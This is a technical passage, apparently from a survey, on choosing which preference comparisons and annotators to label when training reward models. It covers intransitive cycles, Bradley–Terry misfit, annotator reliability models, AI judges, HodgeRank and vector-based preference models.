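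Information gain has the opposite fault. The ensemble members are all trained on the same labels, so they converge on the same scores. The expected information gain from another label is about 0.05 bits when each pair has 10 labels and about 0.005 when each has 100, at which point the rule ranks almost every other pair in the pool higher. Yet the model still predicts 50% where the observed rate is about 70%, a difference of four standard errors on every pair. The ensemble members all make this same error, so their disagreement doesn't reveal it. D-optimal design behaves similarly, because the Fisher information grows with every label, whatever the annotator answers.

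Stopping early does more damage if the labels are spread unevenly across the pairs. After 1,000 labels, with 80% on A–B, the fitted gap between C and B is 0.34, with a standard error of about 0.15. Nearly every plausible set of scores puts C above B, although people prefer B to C 70% of the time.

Wide-gap rules mostly skip the cycle because the fitted gaps between its outputs are small. Suppose a much worse output D loses to A 90% of the time, to B 85% and to C 80%. If the developer only labels pairs that include D, the reward model scores A, B and C by how often each beats D. It ranks the outputs A, B, C, D and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, although C actually beats A 70% of the time. Wide-gap rules still waste fewer labels than entropy does, and they may do little harm in best-of-N selection, because each of A, B and C loses to one of the others anyway.

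| Rule | What it does with the 0.7 cycle | Fitted scores of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Labels all three pairs about equally | Equal |
| Predictive entropy | Keeps selecting all three pairs | Close to equal |
| Greedy rule for unclear winners | Keeps selecting all three pairs | Close to equal |
| Information gain, D-optimal design | Moves on once the scores are precise | Depend on how the labels were split by then |
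| Wide gaps | Mostly skips it | Depend on results against other outputs |

Methods that treat labels as strict constraints fare worst, because a cycle leaves them with no feasible reward function.

### Experiments with unreliable teachers

Researchers have tested how reward learning and selection cope with noise and mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark in which simulated teachers compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. Each teacher has one departure from perfect judgement:

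- The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula.
- The mistake teacher prefers the better clip but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. A moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer if both clips are poor.
- The equal teacher calls a comparison a tie if the clips are close.

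Lee and colleagues trained two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with the skipping and equal teachers but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, so 10% wrong labels was enough to hurt performance. Label smoothing, a training technique that makes a model less certain of each label, didn't help.

They also compared selection rules on a four-legged walking task. Ensemble disagreement and entropy beat random selection, while rules that spread the comparisons over different kinds of behaviour didn't. With a budget of 2,000 comparisons and the equal teacher, the two uncertainty rules led to more ties but better behaviour than the other rules. Near-ties can therefore be worth labelling, at least when the teacher can label them as ties.

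None of these teachers has circular preferences. Each one starts from a single true reward, and even the myopic teacher ranks all clips consistently, though in a different order. The mistake teacher does produce accidental cycles, in 9% of triples (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), but more labels would average them out. Its errors are as common on easy comparisons as on near-ties, which removes one of the usual reasons for avoiding near-ties. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy preferences, uses the same kind of teacher, so its results also concern wrong labels rather than circular preferences.

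For language models, Sun and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They trained reward models on 40,000 labels from a larger reward model, using outputs from six language models, and measured the quality of the top-scored answer out of 500. They compared Bradley–Terry models with classifiers that look at one output at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, the classifiers lost less performance. A 20% reversal rate between two annotators with equal error rates would imply that each is wrong 11% of the time, which is already in the range where classifiers may be preferable.

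A classifier doesn't solve the problem of cycles, because it learns how often each output wins against the outputs it was compared with. In the 0.7 cycle with 80% of the labels on A–B, A wins 66% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 34%. The classifier ranks the outputs A, C, B, as the Bradley–Terry model does, but with gaps nearly twice as wide. Sun and colleagues' labels came from one reward function with noise added, so their experiment couldn't reveal this weakness.

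### Random labels and reweighting

A developer can limit the influence of the selection rule by drawing part of every batch at random. In the cycle with 80% of the labels on A–B, collecting a fifth of all labels on randomly chosen pairs reduces the gap between neighbouring scores from 0.34 to 0.29, and collecting half of them that way reduces it to 0.21. A modest random share therefore leaves most of the distortion in place. The random share is more useful as a test set, because it shows how the model does on pairs the rule would not have selected. It also helps to link outputs that the rule would never compare. Pukdee and colleagues identify such links and the size of the margins as the two things that determine how many labels a fit needs.

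Reweighting removes the distortion directly. The developer multiplies each label's loss by

weight = share of the pair in the target mix ÷ share of the pair in the collected labels

If the target is an equal mix, each A–B label gets a weight of 0.33/0.8 = 0.42 and every other label gets 0.33/0.1 = 3.3. The weighted shares are then equal, so the three scores tie again. This follows from the misfit formula, but the formula doesn't establish how well the weighting works on a large neural network, which may fit individual labels closely whatever their weights.

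Large weights also make the estimates noisier. The effective number of labels, a standard measure of this noise, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here, 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 424 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting loses too many effective labels to be practical when the selection rule is deterministic. Suppose a batch contains the 400 highest-ranked comparisons in a pool of 60,000 plus 100 drawn at random from the rest. To represent the whole pool, each random label needs a weight of 596 and each selected label a weight of 1. The 500 labels are then about as informative as 101 equally weighted ones, and the 400 selected labels contribute almost nothing. Turning the rule's ranking into probabilities and drawing comparisons from those works better. If no comparison is more than four times as likely to be drawn as another, reweighting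 reduces the effective number of labels by at most 36%.

The developer still has to choose the target mix. When the preferences contain a cycle, no mix is neutral, and choosing an equal mix over the pool means ranking outputs by their Borda scores against that pool. For best-of-N selection, pairs of strong outputs probably deserve more weight, because the reward model will have to distinguish between those outputs.

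Another remedy is to delete the labels that cause the contradiction. In *Taming the Judge*, an AI judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt. Liu and colleagues then remove the smallest set of judgements that breaks all the cycles, and score each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. They report more stable training and better models than with ordinary win rates, although each result is the best score from any point in two training runs. This approach is sensible for accidental cycles. In a true cycle of three, however, removing any one of the judgements breaks the cycle, so the winner depends on which one the program happens to remove.

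### Checking for misfit

Some obvious checks miss a cycle. At the best fit, the model predicts the right number of wins for every output, so comparing predicted and actual wins doesn't reveal the cycle. A calibration check can also miss it. In the equally sampled cycle, every prediction is 50%, and if the two outputs appear in random order, the first one wins half the time, so the predictions look calibrated.

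The developer has to look at pairs instead. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures a pair's misfit as the difference between its true and Bradley–Terry log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). In the equally sampled cycle, the misfit is 0.85 for all three pairs. With 80% of the labels on A–B, it is 0.16 for that pair and 1.19 for each of the others. The three misfits add up to 2.54 in both cases, because the Bradley–Terry score gaps sum to zero around the cycle.

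This gives a check that doesn't depend on the sampling. Under Bradley–Terry, the observed log-odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A should add up to zero, apart from chance. With 20 independent labels on each pair in the 0.7 cycle, the expected total is about three standard errors from zero. A total far from zero shows that the model doesn't fit, but it doesn't prove there is a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 90%, the total is −0.94, although the ranking is clearly A, then B, then C.

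Most comparisons get only one label, so the developer has to group them, for example into brief against thorough answers and thorough against friendly ones. Within each group, the average predicted win rate should match the observed one on a random sample of labels that weren't used for training. It takes about 50 labels in a group to reliably detect a difference between 50% and 70%. The groups have to match whatever causes the cycle, so if the rates match for brief against thorough answers, that doesn't show whether there is a cycle involving tone.

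If annotators can answer "about equal", they should choose it often for pairs to which the reward model gives nearly equal scores. If they rarely do, they have preferences that the scores don't capture.

Siththaranjan and colleagues check for hidden context without using groups. Their reward model learns a mean and a spread for each output, and they calculate how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between the means. This share was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same data. Because the two versions differ so much, there is no universal threshold, and the share is most useful for comparing datasets with the same method. The spread can also be used to make the reward model more cautious. When the second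 version scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, it preferred the harmful answer on 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for the standard model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

If these checks show a large misfit on pairs that matter, changing the selection rule won't remove it. The developer then has to either use a model that can represent cycles or decide openly whose preferences the scores should reflect.

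## Repeating a comparison, buying a new one or choosing the annotator

A developer who can afford 5,000 labels can buy one label on each of 5,000 comparisons or three on each of 1,667. They can also choose which annotator answers each comparison, and have an AI judge answer some of them.

### What a majority of three buys

Suppose each annotator independently picks the better output 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry rate for a reward gap of 1. The chance that at least two out of three pick it is

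0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 = 0.82

Five labels raise this to 87% and seven to 91%. The third label is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens on 39% of pairs. Buying it only then gives the same majority with an average of 2.39 labels per pair instead of 3, so the budget covers 2,088 pairs instead of 1,667.

In practice the gain is usually smaller, because 73% is an average over pairs of different difficulty. If annotators are right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 51% on the other half, the average is still 73%, but a majority of three is right only 75% of the time. Voting helps little on the easy pairs because they had few errors to remove, and on the near-ties the majority is still right only slightly more than half the time. Voting also doesn't average out errors that annotators share, such as a preference for long answers.

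Training on the majority label also discards information. At a reward gap of 1, the majority label has only 62% of the Fisher information in the three individual labels. Because a majority is right more often than a single person, a reward model trained on it as if it were one person's label will also overestimate reward gaps, estimating a gap of 1 as 1.5 and a gap of 2 as 3.2. Including all three labels separately in the loss avoids both problems.

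### The same labels on new pairs

Suppose three pairs each have a reward gap of 1, and each pair differs by one point in a different feature. Earlier labels gave 0.2 units of information about each feature's weight, so each weight has a variance of 5. The developer can buy three more labels:

| Purchase | Variance of weight 1 | Variance of weight 2 | Variance of weight 3 | Determinant grows by a factor of |
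|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels on the first pair | 1.27 | 5 | 5 | 3.9 |
| One label on each pair | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 7.8 |

Both purchases add the same total information, but the information from the repeats is all about one weight. If the three pairs had identical feature differences, the two purchases would be equally good.

With few features, even an optimal design repeats comparisons, because there is always a D-optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different comparisons for d features. With ten features that is 55 comparisons, so 5,000 labels would give each about 90 labels on average. With 4,096 features the limit is 8.4 million, and the design is no longer a reason to repeat any comparison.

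Labeling new pairs also covers more of the pool than repeating labels. With one comparison per prompt, 5,000 labels cover half of the 10,000 prompts if each comparison is labeled once, and a sixth if each is labeled three times. If five prompts concern some rare kind of request, random selection misses all five about 3% of the time with single labels and 40% of the time with triple labels.

### When repeats are worth buying

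Repeats can be the better purchase when a new pair costs something to prepare, for example because an expert has to check the outputs before anyone compares them. Suppose the developer wants to know how often thorough answers beat brief ones. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of labels per pair:

labels per pair = √[(cost of preparing a pair ÷ cost of a label) × (variance within pairs ÷ variance between pairs)]

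The variance within pairs is label noise, and the variance between pairs measures how much the true win rate differs from one pair to the next. If thorough answers win 73% of the time on average and the rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across pairs, the variance is 0.175 within pairs and 0.0225 between them. When preparation costs a tenth as much as a label, the formula gives 0.9, so one label per pair is best. When it costs twice as much as a label, about four labels per pair is best.

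High label noise therefore favours repeats only if pairs are expensive or scarce. If pairs are free, one label on each of 300 pairs estimates the average win rate with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for three labels on each of 100 pairs.

Repeats also make sense when a particular pair matters in itself, as in a small test set or with strict constraints, where one wrong label can do lasting damage. They are also needed to measure directly how often people disagree about the same pair.

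There is little direct evidence from RLHF data on whether repeating comparisons or buying new ones trains a better reward model. Most projects collect one label per comparison, and trials that compare the two options on the same budget are hard to find. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three early projects, including InstructGPT, treated all feedback as coming from a single person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. This disagreement doesn't show that repeated labels would have improved the models. When outputs are ordinary and cheap to generate, the calculations above favour single labels for training, with repeats in the pilot and the test set.

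### Models of annotator reliability

The most common model gives each annotator their own reliability factor, called a rationality parameter or β:

P(A beats B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

With β at 0 the annotator flips coins, and with a very large β they always pick the higher-reward output.

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, instead gives each annotator a probability η of answering in line with the Bradley–Terry model. The rest of the time the answer is reversed:

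P(A beats B) = η × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

An annotator with an η of 1 follows the ordinary model, one with an η of 0.5 chooses at random, and one with an η near 0 has misread the instructions and picks the worse output.

The two models make different predictions about easy comparisons:

| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 88% | 68% |
| 3 | 82% | 99.8% | 86% |
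| 6 | 95% | almost 100% | 90% |

Under the rationality model, even a noisy annotator stops making mistakes once the gap is wide enough, whereas the annotator in the last column still gets about 10% of the easiest comparisons wrong under Crowd-BT. The Crowd-BT pattern is closer to how careless annotators behave. A few comparisons with an obvious winner will show which model fits better.

Each model needs an extra assumption before it can be fitted. Doubling every β and halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting one annotator's β to 1. In Crowd-BT, reversing the sign of every score and replacing every η with 1 − η also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to assume that most annotators do better than chance.

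### Choosing the person and the pair together

A selection rule can rank every combination of a pair and an annotator. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend D-optimal design in this way. They give each annotator a separate β for each topic, since someone may judge legal answers well and code badly. With z as the feature difference and I as the information collected so far, one label makes the determinant grow by a factor of

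1 + β² × p(1 − p) × zᵀI⁻¹z, where p = σ(β × θᵀz)

The program buys the combination with the largest value. The annotator affects the result only through β²p(1 − p), which depends on the reward gap:

| β | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.28 | 0.0001 |

For a near-tie, the most reliable annotator is by far the most informative. At a gap of 3, that annotator's label adds almost no information because it is so predictable. The most informative annotator has a reliability β of about 2.4 divided by the gap.

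The table also shows that, at a gap of 1, a label from an expert with a β of 2 carries about twice as much information as a label from an annotator with a β of 1, so the expert's label is worth buying at up to about twice the price.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, reach the same conclusion with a different rule. For a given pair, they choose the annotator who minimises the expected error in the reward weights after one more answer:

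best β = argmin over β of E[error(beliefs after the answer, true weights)]

The expectation covers both the weights that are still plausible and the answers the annotator might give. For example, suppose we know that A is better than B, but the gap could equally well be 0.5 or 3. A perfect annotator picks A in both cases, so the answer provides no information. An annotator with a β of 1 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 95% of the time if it is 3. Their label provides 0.13 bits about the size of the gap, because they are more likely to make a mistake when it is small.

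This result may not apply to best-of-N selection, which doesn't need the size of the gap, so reliable annotators are the safer choice there. The result also depends on knowing β, because we can't infer the gap from mistakes without it. If someone picks A 73% of the time, the gap could be 1 with a β of 1, or 2 with a β of 0.5.

Crowd-BT's selection rule handles unknown reliability by giving credit for learning about the annotator too. It picks the pair and annotator with the highest value of

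expected information about the scores + γ × expected information about η

where γ sets how much of the budget goes towards finding out who is reliable.

### Trials of annotator selection

Barnett and colleagues tested their rule on simulated restaurant recommendations with three features and 21 annotators, whose β values ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 randomly chosen comparisons, the weights learned with the rule were more accurate than those learned by always asking the most reliable annotator, asking one at random or always asking one with a β of 1. The rule selected reliable annotators first, whose answers establish the order quickly, and noisier ones later. However, they gave the rule every annotator's β in advance.

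Freedman and colleagues added the decision of when to ask. In their main test, a program recommends conferences to a student and can spend a day asking one of three professors which kind of paper is more relevant. The program learned the relevance scores more accurately and earned more reward when it chose the professor than when the professor was picked at random. Most developers could gain less than this comparison suggests, because the professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The widest gap in relevance in their example problem is 7 points, so the professor with a β of 0.01 is right at most 52% of the time, and a random choice wastes about two questions in three. The baselines with a fixed schedule were also at a severe disadvantage because they always asked that professor.

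Liu, Shi and Sun ran a simulation with 20 annotators, five topics and 1,000 labels. The error in the estimated weights was 1.25 when their rule chose both the pair and the annotator, 1.48 when it chose only the pair, 2.16 when it chose only the annotator and 3.30 with random choices. Most of the improvement came from choosing pairs. However, all four errors are larger than the 1.12 that guessing zero for every weight would have given by the paper's definition.

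They also used PRISM, a public dataset that records who gave each judgement. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and bought 5,000 labels in batches. They used the reward model to pick the best of two to four answers to each question. The table shows the average score, out of 100, that people had given the chosen answers.

| What the rule chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
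|---|---|---|
| Pair and annotator | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotator only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pair only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Nothing (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both the comparison and the annotator did best each time, but it beat random selection by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. With batches of 100, random selection beat choosing either one alone. Gains were larger on some outside benchmarks. On the easy part of AlpacaEval, for instance, accuracy rose from 79% to 91% with batches of 50.

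A developer starting a new collection may not get even these gains. The 14 groups and 22 topics require 308 β values, and the labels used to estimate them appear to be additional to the 5,000. To fix the scale, Liu, Shi and Sun set β to 1 for every group on one topic, which assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on that topic. Their method remained stable in a simulation with deliberately wrong β values, but they tested only values that were too high. Each PRISM comparison also has only one person's answer, so the trial couldn't show a chosen pair to a different annotator without simulating the answer.

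### When a minority view looks like carelessness

All three papers assume that annotators share one reward function and differ only in how reliably they follow it. Under that assumption, anyone who often disagrees with the fitted scores must be making mistakes.

Suppose eight of ten annotators prefer brief answers, two prefer thorough ones, and these preferences conflict on 30% of comparisons. All ten follow their own preferences 95% of the time, so the two in the minority match the majority's preferred answer on 68% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05). A reliability model gives them a β about a quarter as large as the others', since the log-odds of 68% are about a quarter of those of 95%. On near-ties, the information in a label grows with β², so each of their labels provides about a fifteenth as much. They supply 20% of the labels but 1.6% of the information, and a rule that chooses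 annotators may stop selecting them.

Using a separate β for each topic can make this worse, because a group's β will drop most on the topics where its views differ most. Liu, Shi and Sun suggest that their result supports having people from other fields judge legal answers alongside lawyers. But in their model, non-lawyers are useful because their mistakes reveal the size of the gap, and any different view they hold counts as noise.

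Repeated labels, like those in the pilot, distinguish careless annotators from the two in the minority. A careless annotator with a 68% chance of being right on each comparison will reverse 44% of their answers when they label the same comparisons again, while the two in the minority will reverse about 10%. The two also agree with each other on 90% of comparisons, whereas two careless annotators would agree on 56%.

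Several precautions follow from this:

- Estimate reliability from repeated comparisons and questions with a checkable answer, not from agreement with the majority.
- Give each group of annotators a fixed share of the labels, and let the selection rule choose pairs only within that share.
- Look at where the disagreements fall. Careless errors should appear everywhere, while a different view shows up on particular topics or kinds of answer.
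- Fit a separate reward function for each large group and compare them before pooling the labels.

These precautions don't settle whose preferences the scores should represent. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues list four possible targets: an average over everyone, a score for each subgroup, a score for each person, and a robust compromise. They describe the differences between PRISM's users as a signal rather than a nuisance. Freedman and colleagues leave the question to social choice theory.

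### Dividing the budget between preferences and verified answers

A developer can sometimes pay more to get the correct answer instead of a comparison. For example, a content moderator could glance at two AI risk ratings of a post and say which seems closer, or investigate the post and establish the actual risk. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide a budget between comparisons and correct answers.

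A preference costs 1 and a verified answer costs ρ, which is more than 1. The verified answer also reveals which AI rating was closer. The method works in three steps:

1. A first batch of items with verified answers shows how much each kind of label reduces the variance of the final estimate.
2. The program chooses the probability that each item gets a verified answer, a preference or nothing, so that the expected variance is as small as the budget allows.
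3. After collecting the labels, it combines all three kinds of item into one estimate.

In the simpler version, where every item has the same probabilities, preferences are worth buying whenever

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) ÷ (e₂ − e₃)

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ measure the information about the target in a verified answer, a preference and the free data alone, respectively. If a verified answer adds 10 units of information to the free data and a preference adds 2, the mix should include preferences once a verified answer costs more than five times as much as a preference.

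Preferences can't completely replace verified answers. For example, knowing which of two ratings is closer to the truth doesn't tell us how far off either one is. If the verified answers contain information that the preferences don't, the variance grows without limit as the share of verified answers falls to zero.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on online requests that people had scored for politeness, with two language models supplying the free ratings. It gave shorter confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on human scores, and the intervals still contained the right value about 90% of the time, as intended. However, Dong and colleagues computed the preferences from the human scores, so no preference was wrong. They also estimated how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe", which is a much simpler target than a reward model. The method is most relevant to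 tasks such as coding, where tests can verify an answer but a quick comparison costs less.

### Sending only some comparisons to people

An AI judge can label the whole pool for a fraction of what human annotators cost, but it tends to repeat its mistakes, so three labels from one judge provide less information than three from different people.

One use for human labels is to correct the judge. Suppose a judge prefers the thorough answer in 70% of 1,000 comparisons. On another 100, chosen at random, both the judge and a person give a label, and the judge prefers the thorough answer in 68% and people in 58%. The corrected estimate is 70 − 10 = 60%. How much this helps depends on how often the judge and the people agree on individual comparisons:

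| Agreement on individual comparisons | Standard error of the corrected estimate | Human labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 points | 219 |
| 80% | 4.6 points | 115 |
| 70% | 5.6 points | 78 |

The 100 human labels alone have a standard error of 4.9 points, so at 70% agreement the correction makes the estimate worse. Dong and colleagues avoid this by estimating the correction's weight from the data, and that weight could be zero.

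The other use is routing, in which people label only the comparisons the judge is likely to get wrong. Useful warning signs are that the judge changes its answer when the two outputs swap places, that two judges disagree, or that earlier checks on the same topic found low agreement with people. As with ensembles, these signs miss mistakes that every judge makes confidently, so some human labels should go to random comparisons that the judge seemed sure about.

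## Fitting preferences that stay intransitive

Suppose repeated labels confirm that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. The developer can keep one score per output and accept that the scores will mispredict at least one of these preferences, split the data into parts that each have a consistent ranking, or fit a model that can represent the cycle.

Accepting the loss is often reasonable. With equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, a score model predicts 50% for each, which gives an average log loss of 0.693, compared with 0.611 for the true probabilities. If such pairs make up 5% of the comparisons that matter, a perfect model of the cycle would raise overall accuracy by only one percentage point. It also wouldn't help best-of-N selection among the three outputs, since each loses to another.

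Fitting a separate reward model to each group of annotators works when the cycle comes from pooling groups with different rankings. With three groups, each model fits its own group well but gets only a third of the labels, so its standard errors are about 1.7 times as large. This method fails if the records don't show who gave each label, or if one person's own preferences consistently form a cycle. A developer can also split by criterion and ask separately about accuracy, clarity and tone. A weighted sum of the three scores gives each output a single score, so it can't produce a cycle, but the developer has to choose the weights because the annotators' answers don't determine them.

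### Measuring the cyclic part with HodgeRank

HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2011, separates the part of a preference table that scores can explain from the part they can't. Osting, Xiong and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs*, describe it as a least-squares fit. The margin of A over B is A's share of the labels minus B's, so an 80% win rate gives a margin of 0.6. HodgeRank finds the scores x that minimise

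sum over pairs of (number of labels) × (x(A) − x(B) − margin)²

The remainder splits into local cycles of three outputs and global cycles of more than three, which don't break down into triangles.

Here is the split for three outputs with equal numbers of labels on each pair:

| Pair | Win rate | Margin | Scored part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B over C | 70% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
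| C over A | 60% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The cyclic part is the average margin around the circle, (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. Subtracting it from each margin leaves the scored part, which gives A a score of 0.13 and B and C scores of −0.07 each. The squared margins add up to 0.56, with 0.08 from the scored part and 0.48, or 86%, from the cyclic part. When every pair is compared equally often, HodgeRank and a Bradley–Terry fit both rank outputs by their Borda scores.

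The cyclic share is not very informative unless each pair has several labels. With one label per pair, every margin is 1 or −1. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C, the triple is perfectly consistent but still comes out 11% cyclic, because the margin of A over C is 1 while the other two margins sum to 2.

Global cycles depend on which pairs have labels. If annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D, any contradiction is global. Comparing A with C as well splits the ring into two triangles, which makes any contradiction local. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, warn that with global cycles, removing some comparisons can make any output the winner. According to Osting and colleagues, ranking n outputs takes on the order of n log n different random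 pairs, and on the order of n^1.5 are enough to remove global cycles. For 100 outputs, ignoring constants, that is about 460 and 1,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

Xu and colleagues extend the split to several annotators, adding one part for disagreement about the same pair and another for position bias.

### HodgeRank's sampling schemes

Xu and colleagues also describe two ways to choose the next pair. The first ignores the answers collected so far. It uses a matrix L whose diagonal counts the labels involving each output, and whose other entries are minus the number of labels on each pair. If every label is equally noisy, the Fisher information about the scores is proportional to L. Its smallest nonzero eigenvalue measures how firmly the comparisons tie the outputs together. The scheme picks the pair with the largest value of

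(v(i) − v(j))²

where v is the eigenvector for that eigenvalue. Suppose annotators have compared A with B, B with C and C with D. The entries of v are about 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65, so the scheme joins the two ends of the chain by asking about A and D. That raises the eigenvalue from 0.59 to 2, whereas asking about A and C would raise it only to 1.

The second scheme uses the answers to update a normal distribution over the scores. It then picks the pair with the largest expected information gain and sends it to a random annotator. Pairs with similar scores get more labels than pairs with a clear winner.

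In simulations with 16 items and about a third of the labels wrong, both schemes recovered the true ranking better than random sampling did. Xu and colleagues then replayed three collections of human comparisons, about video quality, image quality and the reading difficulty of documents. The second scheme beat random sampling on all three. On the videos, its rank correlation was roughly 5% higher than Crowd-BT's, and it ran about 33 times as fast. Osting and colleagues, who used the same video data, treated the ranking from all the labels as the truth, so these tests measure how quickly a method reaches that ranking and can't show whether it is right. Early wrong labels sometimes misled the second scheme, and in those cases the first did better.

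Osting and colleagues found that the first scheme's advantage over random pairs shrinks as labels accumulate, if the random draws don't repeat a pair. For small sets of items, they recommend using the scheme until about half of all pairs are labelled (60 of 120 for 16 items), then switching to random pairs. For very large sets, they recommend random pairs from the start.

Both schemes treat the cyclic part of the preferences as noise around the scores. They therefore collect labels that make the scores more precise, rather than labels that would establish a cycle, and they leave the cycle in the residual.

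### Giving each output a vector

HodgeRank needs a table of repeated comparisons, while a reward model has to judge outputs nobody has compared. The general preference model, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, computes a short list of numbers for each output from its text. In the simplest version, A gets (a₁, a₂) and B gets (b₁, b₂), and

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁
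P(A beats B) = σ(s(A, B))

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If every output has 1 as its second number, s becomes a₁ − b₁ and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Otherwise the model can represent a circle. Take three vectors of length 1, pointing in directions 120 degrees apart:

| Output | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
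| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Then s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) are all 0.87, and each output beats the next 70% of the time. With longer vectors, the score is a weighted sum of several such products, and the weights depend on the prompt. With 2K numbers per output, the model can represent any table of probabilities for K outputs.

A pairwise model, which reads both outputs together and predicts the winner, can also represent cycles. But comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 passes through the language model, or twice that if it reads each pair in both orders to correct for position bias. The general preference model needs 100 passes, the same as a reward model.

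In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out another advantage of models that predict pairwise preferences directly. Given enough flexibility and data, such a model's prediction for a pair converges on the share of people who prefer each output, however many labels went to other pairs. The rule for selecting pairs then affects only how fast the model learns. With limited data, the predictions will still be worse on pairs with few labels.

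Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. With Gemma-2B, accuracy rose from 74.9% for Bradley–Terry to 82.3% for the best of four vector lengths. With Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 90.6% to 91.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also built four datasets in which a different criterion decides each pair, so the preferences form a cycle. The general preference model predicted 100% of these labels, and Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but no score model can exceed 67%, because a strict ranking of three outputs agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle.

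After three rounds of training, policies trained with the general preference model beat GPT-4-Turbo's answers more often than policies trained with Bradley–Terry scores did in all four settings. But they also wrote longer answers, and when the win rate was corrected for length, they did worse than the Bradley–Terry policies in all four.

### Combining scores with vectors

A common pattern is a cycle among good answers plus one answer that beats them all. Two-dimensional vectors can't represent this pattern. An output beats only those whose vectors lie within the next half-turn from its own, and the vectors of a cycle go all the way round, so no output can beat every answer in the cycle.

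Huang, Li and colleagues prove this in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (ICML 2026) and argue that longer vectors don't fully solve the problem. For any fixed length, they construct a cycle that leaves no room for a dominant output. But their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance. With four or more numbers per output, different vectors can give the same win rates within that cycle and still leave room for a dominant output, so the proof doesn't rule out any particular set of preferences.

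Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each output a score as well as a vector:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + vᴀᵀWvʙ

W is a matrix that makes the last term, like the product above, change sign when A and B swap places. If that term stays between −1 and 1, an output whose score is 2 points higher than the others beats each of them at least 73% of the time, whatever cycle they form. On artificial data with three outputs in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all, the hybrid learned to recognise the dominant output faster than the general preference model.

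The gains on the harder RewardBench 2 were small:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model, best length | Hybrid, best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Both of the hybrid's leads over Bradley–Terry are below two points, the threshold for noise on this benchmark in the trial of wide-gap selection rules. Design changes that should have lowered scores sometimes raised them. For example, removing the limit on vector length raised the average from 70.7% to 71.3% with the longer vectors on Llama. Huang and colleagues emphasize the category with several equally good answers, where the hybrid scored 74.5% and both alternatives scored 73.5%. Scores in that category move in steps of 0.98 points, which implies 102 test items, so the hybrid's lead is one item.

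The model's two parts don't cleanly separate ranking from cycling. The vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). A developer therefore can't use the size of that term to measure how intransitive the labels are.

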